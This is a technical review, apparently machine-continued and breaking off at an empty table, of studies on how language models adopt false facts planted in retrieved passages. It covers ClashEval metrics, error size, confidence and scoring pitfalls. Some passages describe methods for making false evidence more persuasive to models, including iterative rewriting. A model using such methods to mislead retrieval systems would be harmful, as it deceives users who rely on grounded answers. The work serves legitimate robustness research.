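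Pooling every available case without balancing the halves would lower GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to about 40%. Its 597 known questions come with about 4,540 false passages, but there are only about 680 questions that it got wrong and the original passage would correct. Balancing the halves is sensible because it stops the large number of false passages from rewarding models that ignore documents. But the printed definition of context bias covers only cases where the passage is wrong and the prior answer is right, so its denominator is half of the pooled set.

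The printed formulas differ from the tables in two other ways. The condition for accuracy, "$c$ right or $r(q)$ right", includes cases in which both are right, but the calculation above excludes them. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) introduces TriState-Bench, a benchmark that scores these cases separately as "agreement", alongside "correction" and "resistance". The agreement score would reveal a model that loses a correct answer even when the passage supports it.

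The formula for context bias also counts every wrong answer, whether or not it came from the passage, so GPT-4o's context bias is 0.608 + 0.065 = 0.673. The table compares the three versions, and its fourth column is calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Adoption rate on known items | Context bias as published | Context bias by the printed formula | Accuracy as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
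| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 15.7% | 41.5% | 74.3% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 20.1% | 56.4% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 24.5% | 61.2% | 62.4% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 30.4% | 67.3% | 61.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 31.3% | 76.3% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 26.4% | 79.2% | 50.0% |

The adoption rate and the published context bias are easy to confuse because 31.3% appears as both. It is the adoption rate of Claude Opus, the best of the six models, and the context bias of GPT-3.5, the worst by that measure. Comparisons with later benchmarks should use the adoption rate on known items, because most later papers divide by the number of cases in which the model could have given up a correct answer.

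### Answers that match neither source

Llama 3 has a lower published context bias than GPT-4o, but also a lower accuracy. It gave the planted answer less often, but it also kept its correct prior answer less often, in 20.8% of cases against GPT-4o's 32.7%. Both rates are lower because Llama 3 more often gave an answer that matched neither source, as it did on 26.3% of known items.

Such an answer can be a refusal, a third value or a correct answer in a form that the scoring program missed. In one published example, GPT-4o first answered that Frank Thompson Jr. became chairman of a congressional committee in 1975, then answered 1977 when given a passage with the date 1987.

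Some of Llama 3's answers of this kind probably come from trouble reading the passage. It answered only 52.4% of the Olympic-record questions correctly when the passage contained the right record, compared with 92.1% for GPT-4o. A model that cannot find the right figure in a passage will often miss a planted one too, which lowers its measured context bias.

The treatment of these answers decides which of the two models looks more gullible:

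| Treatment of "neither" answers | GPT-4o | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Kept as a separate category | 60.8% | 52.9% |
| Left out of the calculation | 65.0% | 71.8% |
| Counted as failures | 67.3% | 79.2% |

Longpre and colleagues' memorization ratio leaves out answers that match neither the context nor the stored answer. Jeripity Venkata uses three labels (followed the context, kept the stored answer, neither) and then repeats the analysis twice, counting "neither" once as keeping the stored answer and once as following the context. This shows whether a conclusion depends on how "neither" is counted, as it does for GPT-4o and Llama 3.

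Abstentions should have their own label, because a model that declines to answer has lost its correct answer but has not repeated the false one. Pham Van and Tran also ran ClashEval on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, and compared an ordinary prompt containing the passage with GenRead, a method in which the model writes its own background text and never reads the document. GenRead was right on 14.3% of the records, wrong on 23.8% and gave no answer on the rest. Their figures imply that the ordinary prompt was right on about 21% and wrong on about 61%. The ordinary prompt was more accurate, but GenRead scored higher on correct minus wrong answers, with −9.5 against −40.2. Counting abstentions as errors would hide GenRead's lower rate of wrong answers.

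### Matching and judging answers

Wu and colleagues restricted the form of some answers to make them easier to compare. Years had to have four digits, people's names had to include a first and last name, and cities had to be given without a state. The paper does not explain how the scoring program matched a response to the reference answer. Loose matching could confuse the true answer with the planted one when they differ only slightly. If the true dose is 30 mg and the planted one is 300 mg, a program that searches for "30" will find it in both. A program that ignores small spelling differences may treat the planted "Sandra Gumulya" as the tennis player Sandy Gumulya.

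Strict rules can also fail badly. Pham Van and Tran asked for a list of answers separated by vertical bars, with the most likely first, and their scorer kept only the first entry. Llama-3.1-8B often wrote the drug's name first and the dose second. For a question about Piqray, the scorer therefore compared "Piqray" with "300 MG" and marked the response wrong. A vertical bar appeared in 95.6% of Llama's ClashEval answers but only 1.2% of Qwen's. Scoring the whole response raised Llama's result from −70.2 to −40.2.

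The same fault had lowered its score without passages from −38.3 to −85.1. The fault would do even more damage in a test of adoption, because it would remove most of the known items before the model saw a false passage.

The researchers' first scoring rule was too generous because it accepted any response that contained the right name. They had also used it to train a program that chose among several candidate answers, and the program learned to prefer long answers that listed many names. Under a strict rule, their system's score with Qwen on a different benchmark fell from 48.9 to 19.2, while the other methods' scores changed by a few points. They now use a program to extract a short answer from every long response without seeing the reference answer, then apply strict matching.

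The reference answer may also be wrong. One example in a figure from Wu and colleagues gives 49.45 as the Olympic record time for the men's 10,000 metres in speed skating, a distance that takes skaters more than twelve minutes. The same figure lists 49.45 as GPT-4o's prior answer, so the item counts as known. Automatic filtering can confirm that an answer appears in an excerpt without detecting that the answer is impossible. One bad item is weak evidence of how common such errors are, but it suggests that the answer key needed a human check.

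Many later tests use a language model as the judge, which handles full sentences better. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026), the judge labels each response as correct, adopted, a blend of the two, some other answer or an abstention. In the paper's web-search test, the judge agreed with the majority of human annotators about adoption in 98.5% of 200 audited cases.

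That is good enough for most comparisons, but judges do worse on harder tasks. In *MAGIC* (2025), GPT-4o-mini judged whether a model had correctly located two contradictory sentences in a pair of documents. It agreed with human annotations 74.67% of the time for the answers of o1, a reasoning model, and 48.72% of the time for Mixtral-8x7B's. Recognising a planted name in a short answer is much easier, but the gap between the two models shows that a judge's error rate can depend on the model it is judging, which can distort a ranking.

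Responses containing both values are hard for both programs and judges to score. *Cited but Unused* (2026) describes a question about when the last season of the television show *Jersey Shore* aired, with passages altered to say 2029. Qwen2.5-14B gave a date in December 2029 and added that the dates seemed unusually high and might be an error. The paper counts such a response as following the context because it asserts the planted value. Excluding these responses would raise the share of the model's answers that come from stored knowledge from 13.3% to 20.0%.

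For this model, 58% of the cases that the paper's scoring left undecided contained both values, versus 16% for the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. A scorer that always credits the true value, or always the planted one, would therefore affect the two models' scores very differently. In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen and colleagues accept listed alternative names for an answer and apply special rules to hedged responses. A separate label for blended answers, like the one Yang and colleagues use, is simpler and lets readers choose how to count them.

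### Results on newer models

Pham Van and Tran ran ClashEval on a newer model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, in October 2026. The prompt stated that neither the passage nor the model's own knowledge was automatically authoritative. With altered passages, the model answered 92% of the questions, and 89% of those answers were wrong. With the original passages, it answered 94%, and only 5% of those were wrong.

These figures include questions the model could not have answered from memory, and they count every wrong answer, whether or not it matches the planted one. They therefore do not measure how often the model adopts a planted answer to a question it could answer from memory, and they cannot show whether Qwen3.5 does better or worse than GPT-4o did in 2024.

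Yang and colleagues report a measure much closer to the adoption rate on known items, though they used different questions. They count an item as known if the model answered it correctly in at least two of three attempts without a tool. Their override rate is the share of known items on which the model gives the planted answer. To plant these answers, they altered the results of live web searches, replacing the true answer with a real value that had once been correct or was easy to confuse with it. For example, the altered results named a former German chancellor as the current one.

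On average, the 14 models adopted the planted answer on 68.0% of all items and 56.4% of the items they knew. In a smaller run, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted it about half the time overall, and on 33.3–40.0% of the items they knew.

Those four override rates are well below GPT-4o's 60.8% on ClashEval and slightly above the 31.3% of the 2024 Claude Opus. The comparison is loose because the tests differ. ClashEval includes absurd errors that models easily reject, while this test used only plausible ones, which should make the newer models look worse. On the other hand, the newer models could run further searches before answering. In Jeripity Venkata's one-sentence test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 both had override rates above 90%. Since rates vary this much among models of similar age, differences in test design could easily outweigh any improvement since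 2024.

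## How the size of the error affects adoption

Models adopted ClashEval's small errors more often than its large ones. Later studies mostly found the same pattern. They also show that numerical size is only one of several things that affect how believable an error is, and that models reject some very large errors because those errors reveal the right answer.

### ClashEval's graded errors

Wu and colleagues changed the answers according to a fixed scheme:

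| Type of answer | Planted values | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Doses, records, figures in the news | True value times 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.5, 2, 3, 5 or 10 | 30 mg becomes anything from 3 to 300 mg |
| Years | 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 years earlier or later | 1976 becomes anything from 1876 to 2076 |
| Names and cities | One slight, one significant and one comical change | Bob Green becomes Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface |

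Four of the ten multipliers change a number at least fivefold. At the other end, the smallest numerical error is 20% and the smallest shift in a year is 20 years, so ClashEval can't show whether a model notices a dose that is 2% too high or a date that is one year out. (A worked example in the paper shifts a year by 11 and 77, which the scheme would not produce, so it probably comes from a different version of the data.)

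The olanzapine question, which GPT-4o had answered with 20 mg instead of 30 mg, shows how one item looks across the range.

| Dose in the passage | Multiple of the true dose | Multiple of GPT-4o's prior answer | GPT-4o's answer with the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 mg | 0.1 | 0.15 | 20 mg |
| 12 mg | 0.4 | 0.6 | 20 mg |
| 30 mg (correct) | 1 | 1.5 | 30 mg |
| 45 mg | 1.5 | 2.25 | 45 mg |
| 300 mg | 10 | 15 | 20 mg |

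GPT-4o rejected the three most distant doses and accepted 45 mg. But its prior answer was also wrong here, so when it rejected a false dose, it went back to a different wrong one. The example shows which doses the model would accept, but not whether it would keep a correct answer.

For each domain, Wu and colleagues plotted how often models followed the passage against the perturbation size and fitted a straight line. The lines slope downwards, meaning that models followed the passage less often as the perturbation grew. Models that do better on ClashEval overall start with a lower adoption rate, and their rate falls more steeply. At the same degree of modification, Claude Opus followed wrong passages "30% less" than GPT-4o. This probably means percentage points, because the two models' adoption rates on known items were 31.3% and 60.8%, a difference of 29.5 points but a relative reduction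 of nearly half.

The lines also differ between domains. Wu and colleagues suggest that the range of values a model treats as believable depends on both the model and the field. The models' prior knowledge may explain part of the difference. GPT-4o could answer only about 21 of the 238 news questions from memory, so for almost all of them it had no correct figure to compare with the one in the passage.

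### Distance from the truth or from the prior answer

The paper is inconsistent about what the distance is measured from. Its text describes the gap between the model's prior answer and the value in the passage, but the caption of the plots mentions both the prior and the reference information. According to the data card by Wu and colleagues, the degree of change in the released data is measured from the original, true answer. Only this reading makes sense for names and cities, where "slight" and "comical" describe changes to the true name. The plots therefore most likely show distance from the true answer.

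On known items the two distances are the same. On the rest they can differ a lot. Let $t$ be the true value, $p$ the prior answer and $d$ the planted one, and measure distance as a ratio on a logarithmic scale. Then

$$\Big|\,|\log(d/t)| - |\log(d/p)|\,\Big| \;\le\; |\log(p/t)|$$

so the two can disagree by as much as the model's own error. For olanzapine this is enough to reverse the order. Measured from the truth, 45 mg is closer than 12 mg, and GPT-4o's choices fit the rule that models adopt nearer values. Measured from the prior answer of 20 mg, 12 mg is closer, yet the model rejected it and took 45 mg. One item can't decide which distance matters in general, but it shows that a curve drawn with one could look quite different with the other.

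A model can't measure its distance from the truth, because it has only its stored knowledge and the passage. A large gap between those two doesn't show which is wrong. Pham Van and Tran tested this with a related quantity, the divergence between a model's next-token probabilities with and without the context. When they gave Llama-3.1-8B contexts containing a wrong fact, the average divergence was 0.375 when the model's own answer was right and 0.367 when it was wrong, a difference well within the margin of error.

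A simple safety check that rejects any figure too far from the model's own can fail, as it would for olanzapine. GPT-4o's answer is 20 mg and the correct dose is 30 mg, which is 1.5 times as large. One of ClashEval's planted doses would be 24 mg, only 1.2 times GPT-4o's answer, so any cut-off that rejected it would also reject the correct dose.

### The shape of the decline

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *When to Trust Context*, reused part of ClashEval with four levels of error: subtle (an offset of 20), mild (40), moderate (60) and blatant (100 and 200). In their worked example, an offset of 100 years moves a census from 2006 to 2106. They gave five models 300 questions with altered passages, about 60 at each offset, and included four solved examples in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and, for two of the models, the percentage correct from memory alone.

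| Model | 20 | 40 | 60 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.3 | 31.0 | 38.3 | 57.0 | 61.7 |
| GPT-4o, from memory | 50.0 | 50.0 | 53.3 | 46.7 | 50.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26.7 | 31.7 | 38.3 | 55.0 | 63.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, from memory | 50.0 | 43.3 | 53.3 | 41.7 | 50.0 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 8.3 | 18.3 | 6.7 | 23.3 | 25.0 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 5.0 | 3.3 | 13.3 | 11.7 | 15.0 |
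| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.7 | 8.3 | 11.7 | 8.3 | 15.0 |

A straight line fits GPT-4o and Sonnet reasonably well up to an offset of 100, the limit of ClashEval's own range for years. GPT-4o gains 33.7 points between offsets of 20 and 100. At that rate it would reach 99% at an offset of 200, but it reached only 61.7%. With about 60 questions per offset, each figure could easily be off by ten points, so the uneven rows for the weaker models show little more than a general rise.

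A line was always going to fail somewhere, because a rate can't go below zero or above 100%. There is a more interesting reason for the levelling off. Zhou and colleagues asked each question 32 times without a passage and sorted the questions by how often the answer was right. On questions the model almost always got right, it quickly stopped following the passage as the error grew. On those it rarely or never got right, it followed the passage more than 70% of the time even at the largest offsets. A pooled curve mixes the two groups. If $k$ is the share of questions the model knows,

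$$a(\delta) = k\,a_{\text{known}}(\delta) + (1-k)\,a_{\text{unknown}}(\delta)$$

where $a(\delta)$ is the adoption rate at distance $\delta$. With $k = 0.5$ and a constant 70% on the unknown questions, the pooled rate would never fall below 35%, however absurd the error.

A model that can answer more questions correctly without passages will have a steeper pooled line, even if it handles each of those questions exactly as a weaker model does. This may partly explain why the better models in ClashEval had steeper slopes. It can't explain the gap in slope between Claude Opus and GPT-4o, because they answered 46.3% and 46.7% of the questions correctly without passages.

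Pooling positive and negative errors also hides differences between them. In one ClashEval example where the true year is 1976, GPT-4o adopted 1965 but not 1987, although both are 11 years off. An error that places a past event in the future is clearly impossible, while an error of the same size in the other direction could be plausible.

### Errors that give away the answer

At offsets of 100 and 200, GPT-4o and Sonnet 3.7 did better with the false passage than from memory. GPT-4o, for example, scored 61.7% with the passage and 50.0% from memory. If the offsets are all in years, a likely explanation is that moving a date by exactly one or two centuries leaves its last two digits intact, so a model that sees a census dated 2106 can guess 2006. It is less likely that the rest of the passage or the four solved examples helped with recall, because the smaller offsets should then have shown some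 benefit too.

A passage containing one of ClashEval's comical names can still lead a model to the correct answer. In two published examples, GPT-4o answered incorrectly without the passages, naming Tatiana Poutchek as a tennis player's doubles partner and Kharkiv as a man's birthplace. When the passages gave the names as "Sandy Bubbleyumya" and "Simpsonsopolis", it correctly answered Sandy Gumulya and Simferopol. It had either found the real names elsewhere in the passages or worked them out from the distorted ones. When the passages used the slightly altered names "Sandra Gumulya" and "Sevastopol" instead, GPT-4o adopted them.

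Some of the fall in adoption at the far end of ClashEval's scale may therefore come from models repairing the text without using stored knowledge about the answer. Models can also make the wrong repair. *NumPert* (2025) altered the numbers in factual claims and asked models whether the claims were true. When the new number was an impossible negative value, many models treated the minus sign as a typo. Their accuracy was mostly between 30% and 50%, although Llama 3.3-70B reached 63%.

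### Distance and plausibility

Numerical distance is how far the planted value lies from the true one. Plausibility is how well the claim fits what the model, or a reader, already knows. Values further from the true one are usually less plausible, but not always. ClashEval's faulty speed-skating item gives 49.45 seconds as the reference answer for the men's 10,000 metres. ClashEval treats ten times that, about eight minutes, as an extreme error. Since the race takes more than twelve minutes, the extreme error is the most believable of the planted times. GPT-4o adopted it and rejected only the smallest value, which was under five seconds.

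There is no natural way to measure the size of an error in a name. In an example from Pham Van and Tran, the context is a set of database facts rather than a prose passage, and it credits *The Double Helix* to Vladimir Lenin. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B answered "Vladimir Lenin", but it named James Watson when different instructions made it state its own knowledge first. Pham Van and Tran chose the example to illustrate their method, so it doesn't measure how often this happens, but it shows that a recent model can still adopt an obviously absurd claim.

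In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) varied plausibility directly. They first looked for questions on which a model gave the same answer across differently worded prompts and rejected the alternatives. They then gave the model a passage that agreed with its answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it implausibly. For example, if a model believes that a boulder from an asteroid impact made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the pull of Mars's gravity is a plausible alternative and a dance party is an implausible one.

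In one task, GPT-5.2 had to answer from its own knowledge and ignore the passage. It gave its established answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with that answer, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. This is the clearest evidence that plausibility itself matters, because the comparison doesn't depend on numerical distance.

The questions came from datasets in which more than one answer can be acceptable, so a model that switched to a plausible contradiction was not necessarily wrong. The plausible passages came from the original datasets, whereas GPT-4o wrote the implausible ones by editing the agreeing passage, so some of the gap could come from the editing.

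ConflictBank is a dataset of 533,000 pairs of claims and evidence built from Wikidata. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) reports that, on this dataset, conflicts that seemed reasonable confused models more than explicit factual errors did.

The effect of plausibility depends on the task. When Sun and colleagues asked models only to copy a sentence from the passage, implausible content made little difference, and some models did slightly better with it. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) reports a similarly small effect for models that turned structured data about Czech and Slovak subjects into prose. On a scale from 1 to 5, the main judge model rated the texts based on false data only 0.05 points lower than those based on true data. The effect was three to four times as large in a second judge model's ratings, so part of any measured effect may come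 from the judge.

The size of an error can also stop mattering when the model has no stored fact to compare it with. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes an experiment outside retrieval that planted wrong numbers in the reasoning steps of Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small open model. The errors added one to a number, doubled it, or doubled it and added three. On multistep arithmetic, these errors carried through to the answer in 68.1%, 66.4% and 64.5% of cases, respectively. On school-level word problems, the rates were 6.1%, 5.9% and 8.6%. The rates differed by about 60 points between the two types of problem, but by less than 4 points between error sizes within each type. The model is unlikely to have memorised the intermediate results of a calculation, which may be why larger errors were no easier to reject.

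### Fluency and supporting detail

Two passages can make the same false claim but differ in how well they read and how much support they offer. ClashEval holds these qualities fairly constant by changing the answer and keeping most of the original text, but tests that use passages written from scratch do not. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* warns that false text written by models often has lower perplexity than misinformation written by people, meaning its wording is easier for a language model to predict. A high adoption rate on such passages may partly reflect their fluency.

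Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Facade of Truth*, kept the false claim the same and improved the evidence for it. They started from real news articles and had GPT-4.1 write 4,800 false claims at three levels: overt falsehoods (easy), true context with invented details (medium) and subtle distortions (hard). One copy of the model then drafted supporting evidence, a second looked for conflicts with well-known facts, and a third rewrote the evidence to remove them. The tested models rated each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). GPT-5's average ratings were:

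| False claim | No evidence | First draft | One round of rewriting | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.19 | 1.26 | 2.39 | 2.86 |
| Medium | 1.70 | 1.61 | 3.28 | 3.65 |
| Hard | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.57 | 3.91 |

The first drafts of the evidence had almost no effect, and for the medium and hard claims they made GPT-5 slightly more sceptical. A single round of rewriting raised its ratings by more than a point at every level, even though the falsehood was no smaller. Rewriting both removed factual conflicts and made the evidence read more like journalism, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two changes.

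Belief rose by an average of 93.0% across the models, but this percentage is hard to interpret because the rating scale starts at 1. GPT-5's rating of the easy claims rose by 140% and still ended below the midpoint, while its rating of the hard claims rose by about 102% and ended near 4. The ratings themselves are more informative. Subtle distortions kept higher belief ratings than overt falsehoods at every stage of rewriting.

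Belief ratings measure how strongly a model believes a claim, not how often it adopts one. The models also may not have known the correct answers, since a model can doubt a claim about a recent event without knowing what really happened. But the effect on ratings did carry over to advice. When Wan and colleagues gave models 800 requests for advice with and without the false evidence, the evidence changed 29% of GPT-5's recommendations and 37.6% of Qwen2.5-72B's.

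Supporting detail has an effect beyond added length. Sun and colleagues added explanations to the plausible contradictions, and in a separate condition repeated the plain passage until it was about as long. When models had to answer from their own knowledge, the explanations drew them away from it much more than repetition did. When they had to answer from the passage, repetition worked about as well as the explanations or better.

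### Which errors do the most damage

Models adopt small errors most often, and readers are least likely to notice them. Someone who knows a little about olanzapine would question 300 mg a day but might well accept 45 mg. Having models examine the evidence more closely doesn't necessarily help. Zhou and colleagues had one copy of a model defend the passage's answer and another defend the prior answer, while a third judged the debate. With Claude Sonnet 3.7, accuracy at an offset of 20 fell from 46.7% after one round of debate to 3.3% after five, while at an offset of 200 it fell only from 56.7% to 46.7%.

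The expected harm from an error of size $\delta$ is roughly

$$H(\delta) = a(\delta)\; u(\delta)\; h(\delta)$$

where $a$ is the adoption rate, $u$ the chance that the reader misses the error and $h$ the harm if someone acts on it. Suppose a model adopts a small error 80% of the time and readers miss 90% of those, while for a large error the figures are 30% and 10%. The large error would have to be 24 times as harmful to cause the same expected damage. These figures are invented, but they show why a low adoption rate for absurd errors offers limited comfort.

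The relationship between $h$ and error size varies by domain, and ClashEval's multipliers do not account for this. A passage that overstates a basketball player's points by 20% will rarely hurt anyone, but a dose 20% too high may be harmless for one drug and dangerous for another whose effective and toxic doses are close together. Stored knowledge is a weak safeguard against wrong doses. When Pham Van and Tran ran ClashEval's drug questions without passages, their two models answered 56–58% of them incorrectly.

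## How the model's confidence affects adoption

The models in ClashEval followed a passage less often when they had given their prior answer with high probability, but the effect was modest. Later studies measured confidence in other ways and found anything from a clear effect to none. In one 2026 experiment, most of the recent models showed a clear effect only after they had stated their own answer earlier in the conversation.

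### ClashEval's confidence slopes

To measure prior confidence, Wu and colleagues took the probabilities that a model gave to the tokens of its closed-book answer and averaged their logarithms. Converted back into a probability, the average for an answer with tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$ is

$$\bar p = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid q,\, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\Big)$$

Averaging keeps a long answer from looking uncertain merely because it has many tokens, but it can also hide real uncertainty. Suppose a model gives the first token of a name a probability of 0.3 and each of the three remaining tokens a probability of 0.99. It would produce that name only about 29% of the time, yet the average is 0.73. This may be one reason why the models in ClashEval have such high confidence scores for names they get wrong.

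| Domain | GPT-4o: mean confidence | GPT-4o: correct | Llama 3: mean confidence | Llama 3: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug dosages | 0.82 | 58% | 0.79 | 32% |
| News | 0.47 | 9% | 0.61 | 7% |
| Years | 0.77 | 54% | 0.72 | 16% |
| Olympic records | 0.50 | 63% | 0.76 | 38% |
| Names | 0.85 | 45% | 0.77 | 17% |
| Locations | 0.88 | 58% | 0.85 | 29% |
| All | 0.68 | 47% | 0.73 | 23% |

Llama 3 was more confident than GPT-4o overall but about half as accurate. GPT-4o was about equally confident on news and Olympic records, but answered 9% of the news questions correctly and 63% of the Olympic records questions. The accuracy that corresponds to a confidence of 0.7 therefore depends on the model and the subject.

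Wu and colleagues sorted the prior answers by token probability into ten equal bins, from 0–0.1 to 0.9–1. They plotted the share of responses in each bin that followed the passage and fitted a straight line for each model and domain. They could do this only for GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, because the other models did not expose token probabilities. The analysis therefore excludes Claude Opus, which resisted false passages best.

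The slopes of adoption against confidence ranged from −0.1 to −0.45. At −0.45, a model that followed the passage 95% of the time when it had almost no confidence would still follow it 50% of the time when it was almost certain. At −0.1, the rate would fall only to 85%. Wu and colleagues give questions about years as an example of high sensitivity to confidence and news questions as an example of low sensitivity. The slope was also steeper when the prompt invited the model to use its own judgement.

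### Why a slope is neither a threshold nor a cause

A straight-line relationship between confidence and adoption doesn't identify a confidence level above which a model is safe from false passages. It also doesn't show how the model behaves on a single question. Each question might have its own switching point, with the model always following the passage when its confidence is below that point and never when it is above. If these points were spread evenly across confidence levels, the average adoption rates would still fall along a straight line.

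Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, found much sharper changes in a related experiment. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, to choose between two latitudes for a city. In a second prompt, they claimed that another model, with a stated accuracy, had picked the other option, though no such model existed. They also replaced Gemma's first answer with "xx" so it couldn't see what it had chosen.

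With only two options, the ideal rule is simple. A model with confidence $p$ in its answer, told that an adviser with accuracy $s$ disagrees, should keep its answer if $p > s$. Gemma switched far too readily:

| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Confidence below which switching is right | Confidence at which Gemma switched half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

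Near these points, the fitted curves imply that raising confidence by 0.1 reduced switching by up to 29–43 percentage points, compared with 4.5 for ClashEval's steepest line. Part of the difference may come from how confidence was measured. Kumaran and colleagues first adjusted Gemma's confidence to match how often it was right, which lowered a raw probability of 0.99 to about 0.80. They also used one kind of question, whereas each of ClashEval's lines combines errors of every size.

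ClashEval's slopes don't prove that confidence causes resistance, because Wu and colleagues measured confidence but did not vary it. Confident answers are more often correct, and models may keep correct answers more often than wrong ones for reasons other than confidence, such as clues elsewhere in the passage. The plots do not appear to be limited to known items (those the model answers correctly without the passage), so this difference alone could produce a slope. Suppose a model follows the passage on 60% of known items and 90% of the others, whatever its confidence. If known items make up 10% of the lowest confidence bin and 80% of the highest, the pooled rate falls from 87% to 66%. The slope is then steeper than −0.2, even though confidence has no effect within either group.

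### Other ways to measure confidence

Token probabilities can also cluster near 1. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) tested four models on multiple-choice questions about medical evidence in which the researchers had replaced the treatment, sometimes with an invented word or a toxic substance. The median probability of the chosen answer stayed above 0.9 in every condition and barely differed between the real and replaced treatments. These probabilities measure confidence in the final answer rather than the prior one, but a measure that varies so little is of little use for prediction.

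Some models can rate their own confidence in words. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a model sees its earlier answer in the prompt and picks one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". This method works even when a company does not release token probabilities, but it measures the confidence the model reports after seeing its answer.

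Agreement between repeated answers is another option. For *Investigating Context-Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, Li and colleagues had models answer seven paraphrases of each question and grouped the answers by meaning. If the groups contain $N_1, \dots, N_m$ answers, they define memory strength as

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{N_i}{7}\,\log\frac{N_i}{7}$$

Seven matching answers score the maximum of 0, six matching answers and one different answer score −0.41, and seven different answers score −1.95. The strongest of the study's four groups covers scores from −0.25 to 0, so it contains only questions on which all seven answers matched. This group isn't the same as the known items, because it can include questions to which the model gave the same wrong answer all seven times.

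The models then saw one sentence supporting a different answer. All six kept their own answer more often when memory strength was higher. GPT-4 kept its answer on 50.0% of the questions from Natural Questions, which mostly concern well-known subjects, and on 13.3% of those from PopQA, which includes many obscure ones. Repeating the sentence lowered GPT-4's rate on Natural Questions to 20.2%.

Memory strength was much less useful for comparing models. Llama 3.2-3B had the weakest memory of the six models but kept its own answer on 26.4% of the Natural Questions items, compared with 3.1% for the far larger Llama 2-70B. Claude 3.5 had strong memory but kept its own answer on only 2.0% of the items, because it chose "uncertain" on 41.6% of them.

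### Familiar subjects and changing facts

Both token probability and agreement describe a model's answer. A model's familiarity with the subject gives a more indirect measure. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, expected a model to rely on its stored knowledge when asked how friendly Harry Potter and Lord Voldemort are, but on the context when asked about an unknown Susie and Alia. They defined a persuasion score $\psi$ for a context and a susceptibility score $\chi$ for a question about a particular subject:

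$$\psi(c, q) = \sum_a p(a \mid c, q)\,\log\frac{p(a \mid c, q)}{p(a \mid q)} \qquad\quad \chi(q) = \sum_c p(c)\,\psi(c, q)$$

The persuasion score measures how much a context shifts the probabilities of all possible answers. Susceptibility is the average shift over many contexts, so it is zero if no context changes the probabilities.

Neither score is an adoption rate. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a false context raises the probability that the model gives the planted answer to 0.9. The persuasion score is 0.37 if that probability started at 0.5, and 1.76 if it started at 0.1. The model is equally likely to give the planted answer in both cases, but the score is almost five times as high when the context overturns a confident answer.

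Du and colleagues tested the Pythia models, a family of open models with public training data, on 122 kinds of question about real and invented subjects. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was significantly less susceptible for real subjects than for invented ones on 73 of the 122 when the questions were open, and on 61 when they were yes-or-no. Susceptibility also fell as the subject and its answer appeared together more often in the training data, but the correlation was only −0.23. It ranged from low to high for rare pairs and was seldom high for common ones. The calculations use only the first token of each answer, so they can't distinguish two people whose names begin with the same token.

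How often a fact has changed might also affect whether a model adopts a passage's answer. In *DYNAMICQA*, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) counted how often editors had changed each fact in Wikidata, a public database. They then gave three 7-billion-parameter models passages containing either the original answer or a replacement. Llama 2 switched to the passage's answer in 78.4% of cases for facts with no edits and 61.0% for facts that had changed. The other two models showed a similar gap. For Llama 2, among facts that had changed, the number of edits had a correlation of −0.27 with a persuasion score like that of Du and colleagues. The score's correlation with popularity was about 0.10 in magnitude, and its correlation with disagreement among sampled answers was effectively zero (0.003).

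Augenstein, one of the researchers, calls the result counter-intuitive, since retrieval exists largely to update facts that change. But the result doesn't show that models keep their prior answers much more often for changing facts. Llama 2 repeated its prior answer against the passage in 6.2% of cases for static facts and 9.4% for changing ones. Most of the 17-point fall in switching came from a rise in answers that matched neither the passage nor the prior answer, from about 9% to 24% by the published figures. The models may have had more trouble finding the right answer in the passages about changing facts.

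Marjanović and colleagues found no link between uncertainty and adoption, but this is weaker evidence against ClashEval than it appears. Without a passage, the three models answered only 7–13% of the static and changing questions correctly, so the study mostly measured how easily a passage replaces a wrong answer. All the predictors together explained only about 14% of the variation.

### Stating an answer before seeing the document

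Jeripity Venkata used popularity to test whether recent models resist false evidence more on facts they know well. He divided his 450 PopQA questions into three equal groups by the monthly Wikipedia page views of their subjects, from 27–373 views in the lowest group to 2,893–492,490 in the highest. He gave each model the same false sentence in three situations: on its own before the question, after a reminder of the model's earlier answer, and in a longer conversation where the model's closed-book answer appeared as its own turn and the next message said that a new source disagreed.

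The table gives the adoption rates for the least and most viewed groups.

| Model | Sentence only: least viewed | Sentence only: most viewed | Reminder: least viewed | Reminder: most viewed | Own earlier turn: least viewed | Own earlier turn: most viewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
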